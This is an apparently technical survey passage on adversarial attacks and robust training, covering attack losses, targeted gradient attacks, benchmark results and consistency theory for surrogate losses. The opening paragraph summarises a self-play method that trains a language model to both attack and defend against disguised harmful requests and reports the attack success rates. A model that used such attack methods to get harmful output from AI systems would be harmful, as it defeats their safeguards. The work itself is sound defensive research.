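Score-function estimators are much more practical for language models, because a model that picks its words at random already supplies the noise. The average verdict of a yes-or-no judge is then a smooth function of the parameters, and its gradient is the average of the verdict times the gradient of the log probability of the response. This is the estimator from the start of this section, but with random responses instead of random parameters, so the noise doesn't have to spread over every parameter independently. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train one model as both attacker and defender. A judge model decides whether each response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and the defender loses reward for harmful responses and for refusing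 harmless requests. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of disguised harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks. Against an automated attack that the training didn't include, scored by a different judge, it fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The paper also proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the judge will rate every response as safe, but the judge can be wrong, and the remaining successful attacks show that training had not reached an equilibrium.

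## Which loss should the attacker maximise?

The attacker should maximise the negative of the margin, pushing the margin as low as the budget allows. The margin changes gradually with the perturbation, so the attacker can follow its gradient, and the perturbation with the lowest margin causes an error whenever any perturbation within the budget does. Maximising cross-entropy, the usual choice, does not guarantee this when there are more than two labels. But real attacks take a limited number of gradient steps and may not reach the lowest margin, so the best loss in practice varies between networks. The strongest gradient attacks usually try each wrong label separately.

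### Why the margin is as good as the 0-1 loss

For each wrong label j, define its lead over the true label as

*lead_j(δ) = score of j at x + δ − score of the true label at x + δ*

The margin is minus the largest lead. Robey and colleagues proved that an attacker can replace the 0-1 loss with these leads without losing anything:

*max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[wrong label at x + δ] = 1[max over j and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of lead_j(δ) > 0]*

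To prove it, let j\* and δ\* be the label and perturbation with the largest lead.

- If this lead is positive, j\* has a higher score than the true label at x + δ\*, so δ\* causes an error.
- If it is negative, every wrong label is behind at every allowed perturbation. The true label always has the highest score, so there is no error to find.

The proof does not cover the case where the largest lead is exactly 0. The equivalence still holds there if every tie counts as an error, because δ\* then causes an error, or if no tie does, because then no perturbation causes one. It can fail under a rule such as "pick the first tied label", because δ\* may produce a tie that the rule resolves correctly while another perturbation produces a tie that it resolves incorrectly.

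The attacker can maximise the lead of each wrong label separately and keep the best result. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for each image, so this replaces one problem with a flat loss with nine problems that are differentiable wherever the network is. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, random guesses almost never caused an error. But the margin has a slope of 1 in every input, so an attacker who uses the gradient lowers every input by ε and succeeds in a single step.

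The defender can't use the same trick. The attacker works on one image at a time, so any loss will do if it is higher for every wrong answer than for every right one. The defender averages the loss over many images, so the size of the difference also matters.

The equivalence assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum. In a deep network, the leads are not concave functions of the perturbation, so gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum.

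### How cross-entropy can miss an error

Suppose a network with ten labels gives the true label a probability of 0.11 at one allowed perturbation and every other label at most 0.10. The prediction is correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. At another allowed perturbation, the true label has a probability of 0.49 and a wrong label has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation and miss the error.

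The example follows one by Robey and colleagues, who point out that the problem grows with the number of labels K. The cross-entropy of a correct answer can be almost ln K, which is 2.30 for ten labels and 6.91 for a thousand.

They also constructed a linear classifier for which this happens. Its input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and its scores for the three labels are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The attacker starts at (0, −1), where the first label is correct, and has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

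| Attack | Perturbation | Scores | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | right |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | right |
| Lowest margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | wrong |

The attack on cross-entropy brings the scores of both wrong labels closer to the true label's score, but neither exceeds it. The attack on the margin targets only one wrong label and raises its score above the true label's.

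The reason is visible when we write cross-entropy in terms of the leads:

*cross-entropy = ln(1 + sum over wrong labels j of e^(lead_j))*

With two labels, the sum has a single term, so cross-entropy rises whenever the lead rises, and both losses have the same worst perturbation. With more labels, the terms for several wrong labels slightly behind the correct one can add up to more than the term for a single wrong label slightly ahead of it.

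The formula also shows which errors an exact attacker can miss by maximising cross-entropy. With ten labels, the sum is less than 9 if all nine wrong labels have lower logits than the true one. If a wrong label's logit is higher than the true one's by more than ln 9, or about 2.2, its term alone exceeds 9. So the attacker can miss an error only if no allowed perturbation makes a wrong label more than nine times as probable as the true one.

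### Does training on cross-entropy lose all guarantees?

Robey and colleagues write that using a surrogate in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This is too strong. As in ordinary training, every wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If any allowed perturbation causes an error, the highest cross-entropy within the budget must therefore be at least ln 2. Dividing by ln 2 gives, for every input,

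*adversarial 0-1 loss ≤ (highest cross-entropy within the budget) / ln 2*

The same inequality holds for the averages. A network with an average worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 has an adversarial accuracy of at least 85%, even if the perturbations that maximise cross-entropy are not the ones that cause errors.

With ten labels, if the highest cross-entropy over all allowed perturbations of an image is below 0.69, none of them causes an error. If it is above 2.30, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error. Between these values, an error may or may not exist.

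A high cross-entropy doesn't imply a low adversarial accuracy. A ten-label network that makes no adversarial errors can have an average worst-case cross-entropy of almost 2.30, which is too high for the inequality to guarantee anything about its accuracy. In the four-point example, the threshold t = 0 has an average worst-case cross-entropy of 0.475, so the inequality guarantees an adversarial error of at most 69%, but the actual error is 25%.

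The guarantee also requires the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. A gradient attack may stop below that maximum, so a low measured value does not prove robustness. Attacks on the margin have the same weakness.

Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker minimise the margin and the defender then minimise cross-entropy at the resulting perturbation. With exact attacks, this gives a tighter bound:

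*adversarial 0-1 loss ≤ (cross-entropy at the lowest margin) / ln 2 ≤ (highest cross-entropy) / ln 2*

For the classifier in the table, the three values are 1, 1.33 and 1.40. The proposal therefore improves a guarantee that already held.

### Vanishing gradients and rescaled scores

Cross-entropy has another weakness, which affects even two-label problems. Its gradient is the sum of the gradients of the leads, each multiplied by the probability of that wrong label. If the network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, the wrong labels' probabilities are so small that the computer rounds the gradient to 0, and the attack doesn't change the input. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predictions.

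Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was 0 in almost every coordinate. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made an attack that maximised cross-entropy much more effective. In their main tests, the network was 79.67% accurate against the cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% accurate against AutoAttack. Another network's accuracy was 89.48% against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against an attack that maximised a margin-based loss.

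Researchers often call the negative of the margin the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in a well-known attack in 2017. Its gradient does not vanish just because the network is confident. But its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss ("logit" is another word for score):

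*DLR loss = −(true label's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)*

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first label is correct, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 or adding 1,000 to each doesn't change it. The denominator has to use the third-highest score, because with the second-highest the loss would be −1 for every correct prediction and its gradient would again be zero. The DLR loss is negative for right answers and positive for wrong ones so, apart from ties, maximising it exactly also causes an error whenever one is possible.

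For two labels, Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proposed a reflected loss:

*reflected loss = −ln(1 + e^margin)*

They argue that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the 0-1 loss rather than cross-entropy, which is an upper bound. But with two labels, both losses rise as the margin falls, so an attacker that finds the exact maximum would choose the same perturbation with either. In practice, the losses differ in slope. At a margin of 10, cross-entropy changes by about 0.00005 per unit of margin, while the reflected loss (the lower bound) changes by almost 1. The size of the slope doesn't matter for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, unless the cross-entropy gradient rounds to 0.

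The reflected loss is useful mainly because it allowed Mianjy and Arora to prove a limit on how far projected gradient descent can fall short of the worst perturbation, which most theory assumes it will find. They studied two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to 0. If some allowed perturbation makes the network wrong by a wide enough margin, then after T steps the attack has found one that gives the wrong label at least half its probability at that perturbation, minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. This doesn't guarantee an error. If the wrong label could reach a probability of 90%, for example, the theorem allows the attack to stop at 45%.

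### One attack for each wrong label

Gradient steps on the margin can get stuck even when the classifier is linear. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and two wrong labels have these leads:

*lead₁ = −1 + 0.5δ and lead₂ = −1 − 2δ*

If the attack starts to the right of 0, label 1 is closer to overtaking the true label, so the attack moves right to δ = 1, where lead₁ is −0.5 and the prediction is still correct. If it starts to the left of 0, label 2 is closer, so the attack moves left to δ = −1, where lead₂ is 1 and the prediction is wrong. With two random starts, the attack succeeds with a probability of 75%. Running two attacks, one targeting each label, always succeeds, because each lead is a straight line and has no local maximum below its highest value.

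In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) used an example of this kind to motivate MultiTargeted, an attack that maximises the lead of a different wrong label over the true one at each restart. They tested it on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three labels. When an error was possible, the ordinary attack with two starts found one 96.16% of the time. That rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong label could overtake the true one. MultiTargeted found an error in every case where one was possible.

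Gowal and colleagues proved that MultiTargeted finds a worst perturbation with one run per wrong label if the network is linear within the budget and the set of allowed perturbations is convex. Robey and colleagues say that their result extends this idea to all networks, but they assume that the search succeeds rather than proving it, and then prove that its result is what the attacker needs. Neither result guarantees that gradient steps will find an error in a deep network.

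The attack that Robey and colleagues propose, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), works as follows:

1. Create a separate perturbation for each wrong label.
2. Compute the gradient of that label's lead and take a step that increases it, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, which adapts the step size for each pixel.
3. Move the perturbation back inside the budget and the valid range of pixel values if it has left either.
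4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, for example 30.
5. Compare the final leads and return the perturbation with the largest one.

This is very close to MultiTargeted with one start per label. On CIFAR-10, it takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary attack with the same number of steps, and this multiple grows with the number of labels. Gowal and colleagues reduce the computation by targeting only the wrong labels with the highest scores. On three of their four CIFAR-10 networks, targeting just the top two was significantly stronger than an ordinary attack with the same amount of computation.

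### Which attacks are strongest in practice?

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) compares losses by running the same 100-step attack on 25 adversarially trained networks. The table lists four CIFAR-10 networks by their RobustBench leaderboard names and gives their accuracy under attack, where lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In the last column, the attack switches from cross-entropy to the margin after 50 steps.

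| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Cross-entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 52.24% | 52.59% | 53.55% | 50.29% |
| Zhang2019You | 46.28% | 47.44% | 47.97% | 45.33% |
| Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 56.00% | 51.88% | 51.97% | 51.45% |
| Zhang2020Geometry | 66.67% | 60.40% | 60.59% | 59.78% |

The margin was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy did better on the first two networks. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin beat all three single losses on all 25 networks. Switching between the margin and the DLR loss made almost no difference, probably because the two are similar. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that changing the loss makes the attack search more widely.

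Croce and Hein tested 43 networks with Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. The networks' average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the DLR loss. On individual networks, the margin attack was up to 21 percentage points weaker than the DLR attack and at most 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

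Targeting each wrong label helps on most data sets. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a targeted version of the DLR loss was stronger than the ordinary one in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. Part of this gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the ordinary one five.

Gowal and colleagues gave both kinds of attack the same number of gradient steps. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 53.07%, compared with 53.70% for the ordinary attack. On a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 44.05% and 44.51%. The ordinary attack was slightly stronger on a network for handwritten digits, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. They attribute the difference to the CIFAR-10 networks being nearly linear near the data, which makes targeting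 each label work well. The digit network is not nearly linear there, so it is more useful to start the same attack from many different points.

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. BETA used 30 steps from a single start for each label and was about five times as fast as AutoAttack. The networks' accuracy was only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack. For the most robust of the nine, it was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. But Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, also with 30 steps and one start, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks. The results therefore support attacking each label separately, but they don't show that BETA's plain margin is better than the DLR loss's rescaled margin.

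Le and colleagues (2026) report results for another margin-based method, the minimum-margin attack. The table gives the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per data set at the usual ℓ∞ budgets, and the running time in minutes.

| Data set | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Minimum-margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.39% (5) | 57.61% (5) | 56.01% (2) | 55.54% (104) |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.55% (5) | 28.85% (5) | 27.90% (2) | 27.68% (45) |
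| ImageNet | 29.36% (7) | 27.34% (7) | 25.66% (5) | 25.26% (50) |

The minimum-margin attack comes within 0.5 points of AutoAttack in a small fraction of the time. Cross-entropy overestimates robustness by about 3 to 6 points compared with AutoAttack.

Changing only the attacker's loss can reverse the ranking of two networks. When Auto-PGD attacks networks A and B from the earlier comparison by Le and colleagues, B ranks higher with cross-entropy (70.21% against 67.08%), but A ranks higher with the DLR loss (68.89% against 68.25%).

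No choice of loss helps if the network's gradients are misleading. AutoAttack therefore includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. On one CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss left an accuracy of 32.34%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. All four attacks in AutoAttack together reduced it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on different images.

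## Which smooth losses lead to the same optimum as the 0-1 loss?

With two labels and a free choice of classifier, minimising the worst-case ramp loss also minimises the adversarial 0-1 loss, whatever the data. So does minimising a sigmoid loss shifted slightly to the right. No convex loss has this guarantee, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss. However, convex losses fail only on data where the attacker can make the two labels equally likely somewhere, and choosing the decision threshold after training fixes this. The losses that do have the guarantee are harder to minimise, because they are flat or nearly flat for badly misclassified inputs.

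### Consistency and calibration

With two labels, a classifier needs only one score f(x). It predicts plus when the score is above zero and minus otherwise, so the margin m is f(x) for a plus point and −f(x) for a minus point. The theory covers continuous losses φ(m) that never rise as the margin grows and that approach 0 for large margins. Four of them matter here:

- **Logistic loss:** ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is cross-entropy with two labels.
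- **Hinge loss:** 1 − m for margins below 1, and 0 above.
- **Ramp loss:** 1 for margins below 0, falling linearly to 0 at ρ.
- **Shifted sigmoid loss:** 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)), an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 and passes 1/2 at a margin of τ > 0.

The first two are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph.

A loss is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that drives the average loss to its lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. Adversarial consistency is the same requirement for worst-case losses. The definition uses sequences because there may be no classifier that attains the lowest average loss. For example, if a point always has a positive label, its logistic loss keeps falling as the score grows but never reaches 0.

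Calibration is the same requirement applied to each input separately. Suppose an input has the label plus with probability η, and the classifier gives it the score a. The expected loss is η × φ(a) + (1 − η) × φ(−a). For the logistic loss and η = 0.7, this is lowest at a = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This score is positive, so the classifier correctly predicts plus.

Without an attacker, calibration and consistency are equivalent if any classifier is allowed, because the score at one input doesn't restrict the score at any other. A convex loss then has both properties exactly when its slope at a margin of 0 is negative. The slope is −1/2 for the logistic loss and −1 for the hinge loss, so both are good targets for ordinary training. With an attacker, the loss at a point depends on the scores everywhere within ε of it, so calibration and consistency aren't automatically equivalent.

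### Data on which every convex loss fails

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Their counterexample uses a single input that is equally likely to be plus or minus. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted it to a ball on which the plus and minus points have the same uniform distribution. The attacker's budget is large enough to move any point of the ball to any other.

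The lowest possible adversarial error is 1/2, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. The table compares three classifiers by their worst-case logistic loss.

| Score | Average logistic loss | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.6932 | 50% |
| 0.01 at the centre, −0.01 elsewhere | 0.6982 | 100% |
| 1 everywhere | 0.8133 | 50% |

The second classifier is wrong on every point under attack, because the attacker can always reach a score of the wrong sign. Its logistic loss is still lower than that of the third classifier, which makes half as many errors. If we shrink the second classifier's scores from 0.01 towards 0, its loss approaches the lowest possible value, ln 2 (about 0.6931), while its adversarial error stays at 100%.

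A score of exactly 0 everywhere minimises the loss, and its error is only 50% because the classifier then always predicts minus. But classifiers whose loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum can have the highest possible error. Training only gets close to the minimum, so it isn't enough to check that the exact minimiser is good.

A small version of this example also occurs with the four points on a line. The attacker can move both the point at −0.6 and the point at 0.2 to anywhere between −0.3 and −0.1. If any classifier is allowed, the lowest average logistic loss is 0.3466, which requires a score of 0 throughout that interval. Suppose instead that a classifier's score rises gradually from −0.001 at −0.3 to 0.001 at −0.1, and that it gives large scores of the right sign near the two outer points. Its loss is about 0.3468, but the attacker can make it misclassify both middle points, so its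 adversarial accuracy is 2/4 instead of 3/4.

### The criterion for two labels

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020), Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack. They also described non-convex losses that are calibrated, and concluded that these losses are consistent too. In 2021, Awasthi and colleagues showed that this conclusion is wrong, because a loss can be calibrated for linear classifiers without being consistent. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum, which also corrects their definition of calibration. Their main results about calibration still hold with small changes.

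Meunier and colleagues then allowed any classifier. They found the condition for calibration and conjectured that shifted losses such as the shifted sigmoid are consistent, but could prove only a weaker result. It covers an attacker who commits to an optimal attack before seeing the classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed completed the proof in 2023. A loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution exactly when

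*the lowest value of ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a), over all scores a, is below φ(0)*

The left side is the lowest expected loss on an input whose two labels are equally likely. The right side is the loss for a score of 0, which favors neither label. The criterion therefore requires that, on such an input, a nonzero score of either sign can give a lower expected loss than a score of 0.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose the lowest value equals φ(0), and take the shared distribution from the counterexample:

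1. An attacker can only raise the loss, and without an attacker every input is a coin flip. No classifier can have an average loss below φ(0).
2. Give the centre a score of 1/n and every other point a score of −1/n. The attacker can always reach a margin of −1/n, so the average worst-case loss is φ(−1/n).
3. As n grows, φ(−1/n) approaches φ(0), because φ is continuous. These classifiers approach the lowest possible surrogate loss.
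4. Their adversarial error is 1 for every n, but the optimum is 1/2. The loss is not adversarially consistent.

Every convex loss fails the criterion, because convexity means that the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is at least φ(0). The table gives the result for individual losses.

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest average of φ(a) and φ(−a) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693, at a = 0 | no |
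| Hinge | 1 | 1, for a from −1 to 1 | no |
| Sigmoid, not shifted | 0.5 | 0.5, for every a | no |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5, approached as a grows | yes |
| Ramp | 1 | 0.5, at a = ρ | yes |

A non-convex loss therefore works only if its drop comes at positive margins, so that a narrowly correct answer still has a high loss. The ordinary sigmoid fails because its drop is centred on a margin of 0, and a ramp that fell from 1 at −ρ to 0 at ρ would fail for the same reason.

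The proof of the other direction uses the minimax theorem, which provides an optimal attack on the data. Frank and Niles-Weed show that as a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest adversarial surrogate loss, it also approaches the lowest ordinary surrogate loss on the attacked data, and the optimal attack becomes nearly the worst one against those classifiers. If the criterion holds, the first result keeps almost all scores on the attacked data outside some interval from −c to c. If an attacked plus point has a score above c but could have been perturbed to a negative score, the loss at the negative score would be at least φ(0), which is higher than φ(c) by a fixed amount. Since the attack is nearly the worst, this can happen only for a vanishing share of the data. With a convex loss, both scores could be almost 0 and the difference in loss could be negligible.

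For the ramp loss, there is a much simpler argument, which also gives a rate. The ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. We can also take any classifier and change its score to ρ wherever it predicts plus and to −ρ wherever it predicts minus. Its worst-case ramp loss is then the same as its adversarial 0-1 loss, so the two losses have the same lowest value. Frank and Niles-Weed conclude that

*adversarial error − lowest adversarial error ≤ ramp loss − lowest ramp loss*

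A classifier whose average worst-case ramp loss is within 0.01 of the minimum has an adversarial accuracy within 1 percentage point of the optimum.

### The four points again

In the four-point example, only the threshold t is free, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a smooth loss leads to the same optimum as the 0-1 loss. With the score x − t and a budget of 0.5, the lowest margins are t + 1.5 for the point −2, t + 0.1 for −0.6, −0.3 − t for 0.2, and 1.5 − t for 2. The table shows which values of t minimize each average loss.

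| Loss | Thresholds with the lowest loss | Lowest loss | Adversarial accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | about −0.125 | 0.474 | 2/4 |
| Hinge | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.55 | 2/4 or 3/4 |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | approached as t goes to ±∞ | 0.5 | 2/4 |
| Ramp, ρ = 0.1 | −1.4 to −0.4, and 0 to 1.4 | 0.25 | 3/4 |

Minimising the logistic loss balances the two middle points against each other, and both fail. The hinge loss is constant for thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, because moving the threshold raises the loss of one middle point by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. This range includes the thresholds between −0.3 and −0.1, where both middle points fail, so minimising the hinge loss gives the best adversarial accuracy only by chance.

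The shifted sigmoid does badly although it is adversarially consistent. With τ = 1, a margin has to be well above 1 before the loss is small, and no threshold gives all the points such margins. The loss is lowest when the threshold is so far away that the classifier always gives the same answer. This problem disappears if the defender may also multiply the score by a constant. With the score 100x, the threshold is still 0, the average loss is 0.25, and the accuracy is 3/4.

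Only the ramp loss has all its minima in the right place, but like the 0-1 loss, it is flat between −0.3 and −0.1. Both middle points have negative margins there and a loss of exactly 1, so the average stays at 0.5 and gradient descent that starts at −0.2 never moves. The ramp helps only from −0.4 to −0.3 and from −0.1 to 0, where it has a slope and the 0-1 loss does not. A wider ramp with ρ = 1 extends the useful slopes but leaves the same interval flat.

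The shifted sigmoid always has some slope, but for τ = 1 it is only about 0.00002 at a margin of −10, where the logistic loss has a slope of almost 1. Frank and Niles-Weed expect that minimising the worst-case ramp loss would be an effective way to minimise the adversarial error. They are right about the optimum, but their theorem doesn't cover how training would reach it.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

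Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, defend convex losses. They show that a classifier with a nearly optimal convex loss is also nearly optimal for the adversarial 0-1 loss, provided that we choose its threshold after training instead of fixing it at a score of 0. For the logistic loss, their bound is

*excess adversarial error at the best threshold ≤ 1.22 × √(excess logistic loss)*

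where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. An excess logistic loss of 0.0001 guarantees an adversarial accuracy within 1.2 percentage points of the optimum, and an excess of 0.01 guarantees one within 12 points.

The proof relies on writing the logistic loss as a sum over a continuous range of thresholds s. Each term counts the adversarial errors of the classifier that predicts plus when f(x) is above s, with different weights for errors on plus points and on minus points. The two weights are almost equal near s = 0. A single threshold contributes nothing to the sum, so a classifier with almost the lowest logistic loss can still do badly at s = 0, but not at every threshold near 0. In the first counterexample, the classifier with scores of ±0.01 is wrong everywhere at s = 0, but with any threshold above 0.01 it always predicts minus, which is optimal.

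In the four-point example, moving the threshold from the value that minimizes the logistic loss down to −0.4 or up to 0 raises the adversarial accuracy from 2/4 to 3/4. Either move raises the logistic loss by less than 0.01.

This repair minimises the adversarial 0-1 loss directly, which is easy because it adjusts only one parameter, the threshold. Shifting all the scores by a constant doesn't change which perturbation is worst, so the defender needs to attack each example only once, to find the lowest score of each plus point and the highest score of each minus point. The defender then sorts these scores, counts the errors at each possible threshold, and picks the threshold with the fewest.

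Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training can reach the lowest logistic loss. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs, and gradient descent adjusts only that layer's weights. The attacker always finds the worst perturbation, and training stops while the weights are close to their random initial values. The data can have any distribution, including one with noisy labels. If the width of the network grows as √n with the number of training examples n, and the step size and output scale change with n in a prescribed way, the worst-case logistic loss on new data approaches the lowest value any classifier can achieve. Together with the choice of threshold, this gives optimal adversarial accuracy in the limit.

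This theorem is unusual in showing that adversarial training with a convex loss reaches the optimum on new data, but getting close to that limit takes a very wide network and many examples. For an excess logistic loss of about g, the theorem requires a width of roughly R⁸/g⁸, where R measures how complicated the best classifier is. With R = 1 and constants and logarithms left out, g = 0.1 takes 10⁸ hidden units and, for large perturbations, about 10¹⁰ examples. By the bound above, an excess of 0.1 guarantees only that the adversarial accuracy is within 39 percentage points of the optimum. These sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary.

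The theorem also assumes a perfect attacker, and Li and Telgarsky leave open whether training against a weaker attack such as projected gradient descent could give a similar guarantee. They also note that in their analysis, training stops long before robust overfitting usually begins.

### When convex losses work without a new threshold

Adversarial consistency requires a loss to work for every distribution, so failing on a single unusual distribution disqualifies it. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, shows that for data with a probability density, the usual convex losses work exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy".

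The definition ignores differences that don't affect the error. Let A and B be the plus regions of two optimal classifiers. The classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every region that contains the overlap of A and B and lies inside their union is also the plus region of an optimal classifier. For example, two optimal classifiers are equivalent if they differ only at points that no perturbed data can reach. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

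The four points fail this test. The thresholds −1 and 0 are both optimal, but the threshold −0.2 between them is not. The theorem doesn't apply to single points, but we can spread each one evenly over an interval 0.01 wide. The three thresholds keep their accuracies, so the adversarial Bayes classifier isn't unique and convex losses aren't consistent.

Equivalently, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack leaves no data where both labels are equally likely. For the four points, the optimal attack moves −0.6 and 0.2 to the same place, where plus and minus then have equal weight. If one of the two points were more common, the weights would differ.

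Frank gives two examples with normal distributions:

- **Same spread, different means.** The optimum is unique exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means of −1 and 1, convex losses work for every budget below 1. From 1 on, the attacker can make the two labels indistinguishable. "Always plus" and "always minus" are then both optimal, and a convex loss can lead to a mixture that is worse than either.
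- **Same mean, different spread.** The optimum is unique at every budget, so convex losses always work.

These cases suggest that convex losses often work for smooth data and small budgets, but there is no general theorem. Frank also cites a distribution whose ordinary Bayes classifier is unique but whose adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique at any budget above zero. The methods for checking uniqueness work mainly in one dimension, and nobody has a general method for higher-dimensional data such as photographs.

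Convex losses also work whenever the lowest possible adversarial error is zero. Meunier and colleagues proved this for every loss that is calibrated without an attacker. For cross-entropy, it also follows from the inequality in the previous section, for any number of labels. If some classifier makes no adversarial errors, scaling up its scores can bring the worst-case cross-entropy as close to 0 as desired, and the inequality implies that any classifier with a worst-case cross-entropy near 0 has an adversarial error near 0.

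At the usual perturbation budget, the optimal adversarial accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images is 100%, so minimizing cross-entropy over all possible classifiers would also reach 100%. The inconsistency of convex losses therefore can't explain why a network has low adversarial accuracy on its own training images. The cause must be the limits of the network and the training algorithm. Whether the inconsistency lowers accuracy on new photographs is an open question, because the optimal accuracy on them is unknown.

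### How quickly the error falls

Consistency says nothing about how small the surrogate loss must be before the error is small. In the 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds, Frank proved bounds of the form

*excess adversarial error ≤ K × excess surrogate loss*

The constant K depends on how close to a coin flip the labels are after an optimal attack. Suppose that wherever the attacked data lie, the less likely label has a probability of at most q. Then

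*K = 2.62 / (φ(0) − best expected loss on an input with a label split of q to 1 − q)*

When the lowest possible adversarial error is zero, a better bound holds, with K = 1/φ(0). The table gives K for four losses. The value for the ramp loss comes from Frank and Niles-Weed's bound.

| Closest label split after the attack | Logistic | Hinge | Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
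| 75 to 25 | 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 130 | 13 | 7.9 | 1 |
| 50 to 50 | no bound | no bound | 11 | 1 |

For a split of 60 to 40, an excess logistic loss of 0.001 guarantees accuracy within 13 percentage points of the optimum, while the same excess in ramp loss guarantees accuracy within 0.1 points. Frank notes that the factor of 2.62 may be larger than necessary, so the true differences between the losses could be smaller. An excess of 0.001 is also harder to reach with some losses than with others.

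Consistency depends on how evenly the labels are split after the attack. Bao and colleagues had shown that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers if the original label probabilities are never close to 50/50 (Massart's noise condition). That condition doesn't guarantee consistency when the choice of classifier is unrestricted. The four points have no label noise, but the attacker still creates an exact tie between two of them.

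Frank has a third bound for data that come arbitrarily close to a tie, with none exactly at one. This is typical of overlapping continuous distributions, such as two normal distributions with a small enough budget. The bound depends on how much of the attacked data lies within each distance of an even split, and it is very loose. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1.4 apart, and a budget of 0.2, an excess logistic loss of 10⁻¹⁰ guarantees only an adversarial accuracy within about 18 percentage points of the optimum. Whether the bound can be made much tighter is an open question.

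### Limited sets of classifiers

All the positive results so far compare a classifier with the best one of any kind. If training can only choose from a limited set of classifiers, even the ramp loss can be lowest at one that doesn't minimize the 0-1 loss over that set.

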